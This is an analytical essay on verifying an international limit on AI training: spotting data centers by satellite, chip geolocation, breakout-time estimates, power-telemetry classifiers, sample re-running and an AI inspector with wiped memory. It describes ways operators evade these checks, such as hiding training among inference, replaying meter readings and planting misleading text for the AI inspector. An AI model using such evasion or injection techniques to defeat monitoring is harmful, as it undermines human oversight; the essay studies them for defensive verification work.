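National technical means are the tools a state uses to monitor another state without its cooperation, and satellites are the best known. From above, a modern AI data center is usually recognizable by the cooling units on its roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site they found by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

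Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a foreign site. Cottier and Bye began with high-resolution commercial images of its three zones. The buildings are nearly identical, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't house powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus have dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye used the type, number and size of the cooling units to estimate that the site has 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment, with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

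Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating when the satellite images were taken. One image showed apparent water vapor above a cooling tower. Another showed colored "ghosts" on several fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use, to estimate that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs inside. That is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

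The last step, inferring the number of chips from cooling capacity, is the weakest. Cooling equipment indicates how much heat a building can shed, but a half-empty building has the same towers as a full one, and nobody outside has seen the chips. Epoch AI's cooling model has done fairly well so far. Epoch AI found that its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, although product specifications would allow an error of up to a factor of two. It had tuned the model on some of those same values, however, so the comparison overstates the model's accuracy. Analysts can also misread the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens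 of thousands of chips.

After a broad search of China's main data center hubs, Cottier and Bye think only two other sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is also in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives its capacity as 123,000 H100-equivalents, again on 910C chips. Together, the two Inner Mongolia sites would hold about 270,000 910Cs. Well over half of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by March must be somewhere else.

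Smaller sites are much harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 there is nothing distinctive to see. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect sites below it.

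Infrared images can help establish that a data center is in use, because an operating data center's temperature stays within a narrow range all day. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. It also mentions geophysical sensing, which states already use to look for underground construction.

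A blind trial would replace much of this guesswork. CAISI or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could take a few hundred sites whose contents it knew, mix them with ordinary industrial buildings, and score analysts on how many they found at each size. False alarms would matter as much as misses, because each one uses up an inspection.

### Electricity, informants and intercepts

A site with 10,000 H100s, each drawing 700 watts, uses about 10 megawatts day and night, counting cooling and other equipment. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, so a heavy, constant load is a clue that a site holds AI chips, but it isn't proof. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and note that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States alone has at least 137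 such mines.

Inspectors could visit a few thousand suspicious sites, and MIRI's draft agreement suggests sending them to every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. They could not visit every site that might hold 100 chips, because millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power. Monitoring consumption also requires the local utility's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a rival has to rely on visible power lines and substations, which show how much power a site could draw, not how much it does. Large AI data centers typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

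People can reveal sites that sensors miss. Building and running a data center takes construction crews, cooling technicians, equipment vendors and operators, any of whom might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence officer. MIRI's draft relies heavily on whistleblowers for this reason. It argues that governments would sign such an agreement only amid widespread alarm about AI, when more people would be willing to report a hidden site. This is plausible for the United States, but whistleblowing is much more dangerous in China.

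IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute, without waiting for an agreement. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip accounting, much as they already track nuclear material to support international inspectors. IFP gives two reasons. Devices that verify what a data center is doing are of little use if the other side has a second data center that nobody knows about. Governments may also want a deal before those devices are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do most of the checking.

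The agencies' methods have no public error rate, and only the agencies can compare their past assessments of foreign data centers with what turned out to be there.

### Chips that report their own location

A chip could also help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. Suppose chips sold to a data center in Kuala Lumpur end up in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometers away. The round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds, much longer than it should take for a chip in the city.

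The method gives a maximum distance between the chip and a server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum and take indirect routes, and every extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to that distance. Using several servers shrinks the area where the chip might be, but the result is still more likely to identify a country than a building. That would be enough to catch many diverted exports, but not to reveal a secret site inside the country that bought the chips.

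The result also depends on the key staying inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the protocols relatively straightforward but warns that current chips probably aren't secure against tampering. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based location tracking their lowest readiness grade. Existing chips would need a firmware update, which their owners could decline. In its draft, MIRI proposes bundling the update with security patches to encourage adoption, and expects the method to work mainly against individuals and companies, since a determined state could defeat it. The next step would be to test the method on ordinary data center networks, measure the typical error in kilometers, and then have NSA engineers try to break it.

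### Breakout time

How many chips a government can afford to miss depends on what someone could do with them before anyone noticed. Breakout time is how long an actor needs, once it starts, to complete a prohibited AI activity. For a training run,

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 10,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. If better methods halve the requirement every eight months, the rate used earlier, the run will need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, and the same cluster could finish it in about 36 days.

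Errors in counting a site's chips lead to errors in estimating how soon it could reach a given amount of compute. A hidden site the size of Horinger would take about 36 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on the central estimate, 80 days at the low end of the confidence interval and 21 at the high end. A government that needed a month to notice and respond would be too late only in the last case.

By the same formula, all the 910Cs Huawei sold by March 2026 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days if they could work on one run at 40% utilization. Huawei's output is only 4% of Nvidia's, which leaves China far behind in an AI race, but it is more than enough to break an agreement. Export controls alone therefore can't enforce a halt, which would also require monitoring the chips already in China.

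*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses breakout times to set how fast that must happen. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP makes these times short. The draft cautiously assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, so the table also gives the times at 40% utilization.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, full speed | Time at 40% utilization | Deadline for registering the cluster |
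|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 289 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls at or just before the time a cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run. Starting with the biggest sites also covers most of the chips quickly, because a few large data centers hold the great majority of them. Clusters of under 1,000 chips would then move into monitored buildings.

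The schedule looks optimistic because it assumes that governments have been tracking every domestic cluster above 1,000 chips before the agreement begins, and that foreign inspectors can enter the largest sites on the first day. A government could come close to tracking all its domestic clusters by using sales records and legal penalties. The pace of foreign inspections would depend on the host, and a host that meant to cheat could delay inspectors by a few days at a time, which would be long enough to hide a 10,000-chip cluster.

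A higher limit would make the problem much easier. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is too small for satellites to find reliably. At 40% utilization, it would reach MIRI's limit in 29 days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Because MIRI's limit is low, the agreement depends on finding sites that current methods tend to miss.

The formula covers only the final training run. Preparing data, running experiments and post-training take extra time, but a cheater who began before signing has less left to do. Barnett and Scher ask how long a country without the chips would need to produce them, build a data center and reach a given level of capability. Including that time would lengthen the estimate, perhaps by years. Much of the evidence is industrial intelligence that only governments collect.

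### How far several methods add up

Suppose sales records, satellite images and human sources each have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden site. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they find it 87.5% of the time. If all three miss the same sites, the combined chance stays at 50%.

The truth probably lies between those figures. If none of the methods can find 30% of hidden sites, and each method finds five in seven of the rest, each still has a 50% chance overall, but the combined chance is only 68%. Satellite images, infrared and electricity data are especially likely to fail together, because all three depend on a site using a lot of power and producing a lot of heat. Sales records don't depend on either, so they are a better complement. Human sources also depend partly on a site's size, since a small site employs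 fewer people who might talk.

Agencies could estimate the overlap from past cases by listing foreign facilities that were eventually discovered, including nuclear and missile sites, and recording which methods found each one and which failed. Without that estimate, multiplying the separate rates would give negotiators false confidence.

### Chips outside any declared data center

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its sites, outsiders can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Military facilities are the hardest case politically. Both the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army may have legitimate computing there that they don't want a rival to see, and the United States would have to offer at home any access it demanded in China. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such disputes out of their analysis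 but acknowledge that these disputes may cause trouble before the technical limits do.

One partial solution is for inspectors to check the designs of new data centers for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency examines the designs of nuclear plants in a similar way. Supply records are another partial solution, since they can show that a defense ministry bought chips without revealing what it does with them.

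Consumer chips, such as gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors, can also do AI work, but far too many people own them for a registry to be practical. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis, and Barnett and colleagues give the technology for monitoring them a low rating. Leaving them unmonitored is tolerable for now because specialized chips are better at AI work, but it would not be if algorithmic progress made dangerous training possible on a few thousand graphics cards.

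Spreading training over many sites weakens the link between a building's size and the danger it poses. Slow connections between sites usually waste some of the chips' time, which appears in the formula as lower utilization. If spreading out a run cut utilization from 40% to 10%, breakout time would quadruple, and 10,000 chips would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If engineers reduced the loss to a few percent, small sites could together do the work of a large one, and satellite detection would lose much of its value. Government laboratories could measure the loss at different connection speeds, and negotiators could use the results to judge how small a site they have to worry about.

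Recording each chip when it leaves the factory would help find both hidden and scattered sites, because it doesn't depend on what the building looks like. But it wouldn't cover chips sold before the records began, and each year of unrecorded sales adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to search for. Barnett and colleagues therefore want international tracking to start soon, well before anyone agrees on a halt.

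## Checking what a known data center is doing

Suppose China declares a data center with 10,000 AI chips and says they only answer users' requests. American inspectors want to know whether some of them are training a forbidden model. The Chinese operator doesn't want the inspectors to see its model weights, code or customer data, and American companies would feel the same about Chinese inspectors. A good check would reveal whether the site had broken the rules and almost nothing else.

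Inspectors have to confirm that the work the operator declares took place, that it was allowed, and that it accounts for all of the site's computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalog of methods that Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI first published in 2024, calls this last check "compute accounting." The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, inspectors test the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

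The share of chip-hours that inspectors need to confirm depends on the compute limit. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95% of them, the other 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip assumed earlier. A cheater using only the unconfirmed hours would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about two months, but would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

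IFP describes four ways to check what chips are doing.

| Method | What the checker receives | Result | What has to be trustworthy | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Power draw and similar readings | Whether the chips are probably training | The meter and its readings | Works in small experiments |
| Security features in chips | A signed record of the software loaded | Whether the software is on an approved list | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key | On sale in basic form, not secure enough for rival states |
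| Re-running a sample | Fingerprints of all records, full data for a few | Whether the records are accurate | The completeness of the records and the place where the re-run happens | Works in software, without a secure facility |
| AI inspector | Code, logs and data, seen only by an AI system | A short answer agreed in advance | The AI model, its computer and the wiping of its memory | An idea |

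### Power draw and other telemetry

Each step of training has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each weight contributed to the errors, and in the optimizer update they change the weights. Inference, or running the model, uses only forward passes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. Large training jobs also synchronize thousands of chips, so their power use peaks together.

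*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already provide are enough to detect training. The researchers recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier used these readings to determine whether a chip was training and was right 98.2% of the time, without access to weights, data or code.

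Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier, retraining it after each round. They devised 20 families of disguise, such as mixing a little training into a lot of inference. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. It was right 92.2% of the time on average. The classifier did worst when the cheater had a copy of it and could pause training whenever the copy started to detect it. These attacks evaded the version they targeted up to 94% of the time. After retraining on related attacks, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of the ones it hadn't seen.

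The results for several chips working together are more encouraging and more relevant to frontier training. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training in these experiments, although they used at most eight chips. False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, it would flag about 300 chips at a site with 10,000 chips that weren't training, and inspectors would need an easy second check for those.

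All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. They reach the inspector through software the operator controls, so the operator could record readings from a permitted job and replay them during a forbidden one. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measuring how quickly a chip responds to set computations, which changes if the chip is busy with something else. These timings give statistical clues even when the chip's own counters are unreliable.

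Inspectors could also bring their own meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip draws less power while it waits for its memory during that phase.

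Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having trained on them. The fourth was to train a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and hide those brief updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this one between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade it more often.

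The four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. At 69%, the 10,000-chip cluster that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.9 days would need more than nine days, which would give inspectors more time to notice. But the experiment covered only one chip, and someone would have to install and guard the probes. A trial on a thousand or more chips running a mixture of jobs, with a skilled team trying to hide training among them, would show whether detection remains accurate. The Department of Energy's laboratories could host such a trial.

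Even a perfect meter couldn't verify compliance with many rules. It wouldn't show which model was running or how much training that model had already received. It also couldn't distinguish serving customers from automated AI research, a distinction IFP's pacing scheme requires.

### Security features in the chip

A chip can keep a record of the software it runs. Nvidia already sells a version called Confidential Computing. At startup, the chip checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. When a program loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes, and signs it with a secret key. An inspector compares the signed hash with the hashes of approved programs, without seeing the customer's data.

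Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, hope that better hardware will let a developer prove that a model passed certain safety tests, or that its training included particular safeguards, while keeping the details private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that features inside the chip could eventually have a smaller margin of error than any other method.

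Chip-based monitoring faces two serious obstacles. First, a hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal what the program does, and a programmer can hide a training routine inside code that looks harmless. Second, the operator has the chip for years, which gives it time to extract the key that signs the chip's records. Anyone who has the key can sign false records that look perfect, so an accuracy rate would mean little. The useful measure is how much time and money a capable attacker needs. Barnett and colleagues gave chip-based monitoring their lowest readiness grade in 2025. If existing chips turn out to be insecure, owners might have to replace them.

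### Re-running a sample of the work

A tax office doesn't examine every receipt, because the possibility of an audit discourages most cheating. IFP applies the same reasoning to computation. For a data center that runs models, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The operator records every job, including the input, the output, the model and the software version.
2. It immediately gives the inspectors a hash of each record. The hash conceals the contents but prevents the operator from changing them later.
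3. The inspectors pick some records at random.
4. The operator sends the full data for those records to a secure facility that both sides trust, and a computer there repeats the work.
5. The inspectors learn whether the results match.

Suppose a forbidden training run fills k segments of recorded computing time, and the operator has labeled each one as something else. If the inspectors re-run each segment with probability s, a given segment escapes with probability 1 − s, and all of them escape with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

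1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 1% and k = 300, the chance of catching the operator is about 95%. With s = 0.1%, it falls to 26%. Large runs are easier to catch because they fill more segments. If a segment is one hour's work by a server with eight chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP fills about 87,000 segments, and re-running one segment in 10,000 would catch the operator more than 99.9% of the time.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate how many records inspectors need to check. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with 96% probability, however many records the site produces. That makes inspecting a very large site practical, but 0.1% of a million chips is 1,000 chips, which is more than enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

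The formula accounts for false records but not missing ones. If the operator never records the forbidden job, inspectors have no segment of it to draw, and re-running the other segments won't reveal it. The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict the draw and that re-running a false record always exposes it. If re-running exposed false records only half the time, the 95% in the example would fall to 78%.

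An operator could also lie about how fast a job runs. Suppose a permitted job could run at 40% of the chips' rated speed, but the operator declares 30%. The job would finish in three quarters of the declared time, leaving the last quarter free for something else, and every record would still pass inspection. To prevent this, inspectors need their own estimate of how long each job should take and meter readings to compare it with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such estimates among the unsolved problems.

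To partly make up for missing records, Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every line between the data center and the outside world to hash everything that passes through. Inspectors could later pick any hash and demand the original message. A secret job could still run inside the building, but its results would be hard to send out. The device would work only if guards also prevented anyone from laying another cable or carrying the weights out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

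Repeating a computation exactly is difficult. Computers round off each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers.

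Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates this noise. The operator and the checker use the same random seed, the starting number that fixes a model's random choices, and more than 98% of tokens then match. The checker uses the size of the remaining mismatches to judge whether something is wrong. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly separate honest output from that of a model stored at lower precision. It had more trouble detecting one small change of settings when the operator and checker used different chips. Checking also takes less computing than generating, because the checker can process a finished answer all at once, often three to five times faster. Re-running 1% of the inference at a 10,000-chip site might therefore take 20 to 35 chips.

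A checker that tolerates any mismatch leaves some room to hide things, such as secret messages in the choice of words. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that checkers can mostly avoid tolerating mismatches. Standard software gave results identical to the last bit as long as the checker knew the chip model, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. The exception was some compressed models, whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips, so the checker doesn't need to own the same hardware. The main demonstration used a model with 4 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models.

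Both experiments concern inference, while a halt would mainly restrict training. Inspectors can also re-run pieces of a training job, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator might design code or data to make a forged record pass. It recommends that researchers develop tests for this.

In principle, cryptography could replace the trusted facility. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a thousand-token answer would take about a month. IFP suggests offering prizes for faster proofs and cites an earlier competition on zero-knowledge cryptography, which produced average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times. Even if it ran 11.3 times faster, the system would need about four minutes per token.

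Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order", because it would hold both sides' secrets.

### An AI inspector with its memory wiped

Some rules depend on the purpose of the work, such as one that limits automated AI research but exempts safety research. Somebody has to read the research to determine whether it is exempt, and a human inspector from a rival country would learn trade secrets by reading it.

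IFP suggests that an AI system could inspect the operator's code, logs and data. The two sides would agree on a model and a question, then run the model on an isolated computer with access to this material. The model would return a minimal answer, such as that no breach had occurred, and the two sides would then wipe its memory. The operator would have to be confident that the answer contained nothing else. Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million, so an agreement would have to limit the number of questions.

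The other side would worry that the operator, who controls every file the model reads, could plant text that tricks it into giving the wrong answer, after practicing on its own copy. IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and defenses, and would use an AI inspector only alongside other methods. Barnett and colleagues rated automated auditors low on readiness in 2025. Models have since become much better at reading code, but that doesn't make them hard to deceive.

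A company could test the idea on its own research logs. One team would plant violations in some of them, along with text meant to mislead the model, and another would count the violations the model missed and its false positives. IFP warns that some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows reinforcement learning only when the aim is to improve a model's alignment.

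### Hardware that the other side may have touched

Every method on IFP's list relies on hardware that one side could have altered. If an American company makes the monitoring device, China may suspect that the device copies secrets. After the device has been in a Chinese data center for a year, the United States may suspect that the operator has changed it to give false readings. The same fears apply in reverse to a Chinese-made device in a Virginia data center.

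Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single hardware inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could corrupt a circuit design bought from an outside supplier, change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon inside a finished chip package, and a software update couldn't repair any of these changes.

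Cankaya and colleagues therefore avoid processors that both sides would have to trust. Their design sends outgoing hashes through a passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, so the operator sees exactly what the inspectors receive. The device also uses random numbers to overwrite parts of each message where an operator could hide information. The two sides generate these numbers together so that neither can control the result.

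This works for recording traffic, but a facility that re-runs computations still needs computers that hold the operator's weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using small clusters that both sides guard, and researching ways to scan finished chips to check that they match a published design. Cankaya's program might help because ordinary processors come from more suppliers than AI chips do, though it would surely run much more slowly on them.

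IFP acknowledges that foreign governments may trust the technology less if the US government helps develop it, but considers speed more important than early foreign involvement. That may be a mistake, because having a device ready early doesn't help if China won't install it. Publishing the designs and inviting Chinese engineers to attack them would take some time, but it would also reveal which parts China objects to.

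### What inspectors could do now

Monitoring can range from a few sealed meters that send readings to a foreign capital while the data center works as usual, to inspectors who are in the building every day and can open any server rack. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would begin with ongoing physical access to the chips, because robust checks probably require it, and move toward security features in the chips once those worked. More kinds of AI work could then continue, with fewer inspections.

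Verification with high access is less elegant but mostly uses existing tools. Barnett and colleagues give their top readiness grade to periodic inspections, continuous monitoring by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, and controls on the data center as a whole. Inspectors could already count the chips and compare the total with sales records. They could also see which racks have power, attach their own meters and interview the staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes interviews and whistleblower programs as relatively simple, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

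Inspectors could also restrict the connections between servers. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while many finished models can each run on a single server. Removing the fast cables would make large-scale training very inefficient, and an inspector can check cables without learning anything about the software. But removing the cables would also slow down models too big for one server, and it would do little to stop post-training on a few chips or research by AI agents.

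A shutdown is the easiest thing to verify, since chips without power can't compute. IFP says governments that want a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or close data centers. It warns that without better verification technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". People who want only to pace AI research therefore need this technology more than MIRI does.

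### Building prototypes and attacking them

IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, even by optimistic measures. Most of the promising ideas have no working prototype. IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would decide what needs checking under an agreement, set deadlines and pay technical teams.

The cost of hardware is one bottleneck. An advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. The consortium would arrange shared testbeds, partly with equipment from AI and cloud companies, where researchers could tamper with components and break them. Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as identifying a workload from readings that someone has tried to disguise.

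IFP also proposes a larger competition between teams, possibly from national AI institutes or companies. Each team would control a cluster of under a megawatt and sign mock agreements with the others, for example to run only inference. The organizers would pay teams for cheating without getting caught and for proving that another team had cheated. This should produce much better evidence than a developer's tests of its own device, though IFP concedes that the competition wouldn't match what a government might attempt against a real agreement.

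A pilot data center would then show whether the parts work together at a reasonable price. IFP wants intelligence agencies to attack the pilot, since they know how a foreign intelligence service would do it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would fund complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science.

The precedent IFP cites is Project Vela, in which ARPA (now DARPA) developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Vela supports the case for government funding, because no company had a commercial reason to detect Soviet nuclear tests. It's a weaker guide to the technical problem, because its satellites could detect a nuclear explosion without Soviet help, whereas most methods for checking a data center need the operator to let somebody in.

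Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, which develops verification technology, is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs and which model they have loaded. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. The institute plans the attacks used to test the equipment without showing Lucid the plan, and the partners have agreed to publish failures as well as successes.

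That independence matters because Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in a good result. Lucid does acknowledge that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system isn't good enough for a treaty. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Lucid cites a progress review by the engineering firm Amodo, which found that the algorithms for re-running computations had advanced well. Amodo rated physical audits, the installation of network taps and the security of the re-run servers as not on track, and found that work on attacking re-run systems hadn't started.

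### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Meters are cheap, but replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Re-running work requires a separate secure cluster, and with the network device, an operator would have to store all its traffic for as long as the agreement specified. MIRI's draft acknowledges that verification would impose costs on industry and might leak sensitive information.

The stored traffic would include customers' conversations. Hashes keep these from the inspectors, but the full text would sit in an archive that thieves, courts and the operator's own government might want to read. Re-running a sample would also send some of these conversations to another facility.

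Meters can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and that some have reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. A foreign inspector with a fast probe on the power cable might learn much more than whether the chip was training. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest slower probes as a compromise, since accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, about 39,000 a second. An agreement could require such probes, and government laboratories could measure how much secret information a probe would still reveal at each speed.

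The broadest objection is that a system for watching computers could spread beyond dangerous AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification without restraint could hold back innovation and concentrate information and power. It proposes monitoring only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exclude ordinary businesses and personal computers. Pressure to lower that threshold would grow as better methods reduced the number of chips a dangerous project needed. The paper also warns about devices that can enforce rules as well as check them, because whoever controlled a remote switch could turn off a rival's data centers. It suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action.

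## Intelligence on foreign AI projects

Meters and re-run samples can show only what the chips in a declared data center have already done. To learn what the owner plans to do next, or whether a second team is working at an undeclared site, a government needs informants, intercepted messages and a careful reading of what the other side publishes. Barnett and Scher ask how large the risk of secret AI projects is and how governments could detect them. Outsiders can't say much about detection because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, public information reveals little about what intelligence agencies achieve when they combine all their methods.

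### What hardware doesn't reveal

Human intelligence comes from people, including recruited officials and defectors. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, and open-source intelligence comes from public material such as papers, speeches and job advertisements. The table matches these three types of intelligence to five things a government would want to know about a foreign project.

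| What agencies need to know | Most promising sources | What outsiders can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Its leaders' aims | Human sources near senior officials, intercepts | Declared policy, from speeches and published plans |
| Its research direction | Intercepts from laboratories, human sources on the staff | Published methods and released models, usually months late |
| Who has joined or stopped publishing | Open sources first, then human sources | Many of the departures, few of the reasons |
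| Its ties to the military | Intercepts, financial records | Public contracts and joint papers, but no classified work |
| Whether a secret effort exists | Defectors, intercepts, financial records | Very little |

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the direction of Chinese AI research, because Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models and often describe how they trained them. Secret projects are much harder to learn about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few of them. He cites Barnett's analysis of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the methods behind these models came from experiments that used less than the equivalent of eight H100s.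 Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. The research would become easier to notice later, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on more chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using cyber espionage and human sources, such as spies and whistleblowers, to judge how capable a secret project's AI has become. It rates cyber espionage as feasible within one to three years. Recruiting spies in China is slow and dangerous. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, and finding a replacement with the right access can take years.

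### Tracking the experts

If the early work on an AI project is nearly invisible, tracking researchers may be the best way to detect it. MIRI estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, which is few enough for an agency to list them by name and notice who disappears.

A lack of publications once helped reveal a secret weapons program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission, found almost none, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. The lack of papers was strong evidence because physicists had few other reasons to stop publishing on such an exciting subject. It would be weaker evidence of a secret AI project, because AI researchers' employers also want to keep methods from competitors. IFP notes that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020,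 and that companies now disclose very little.

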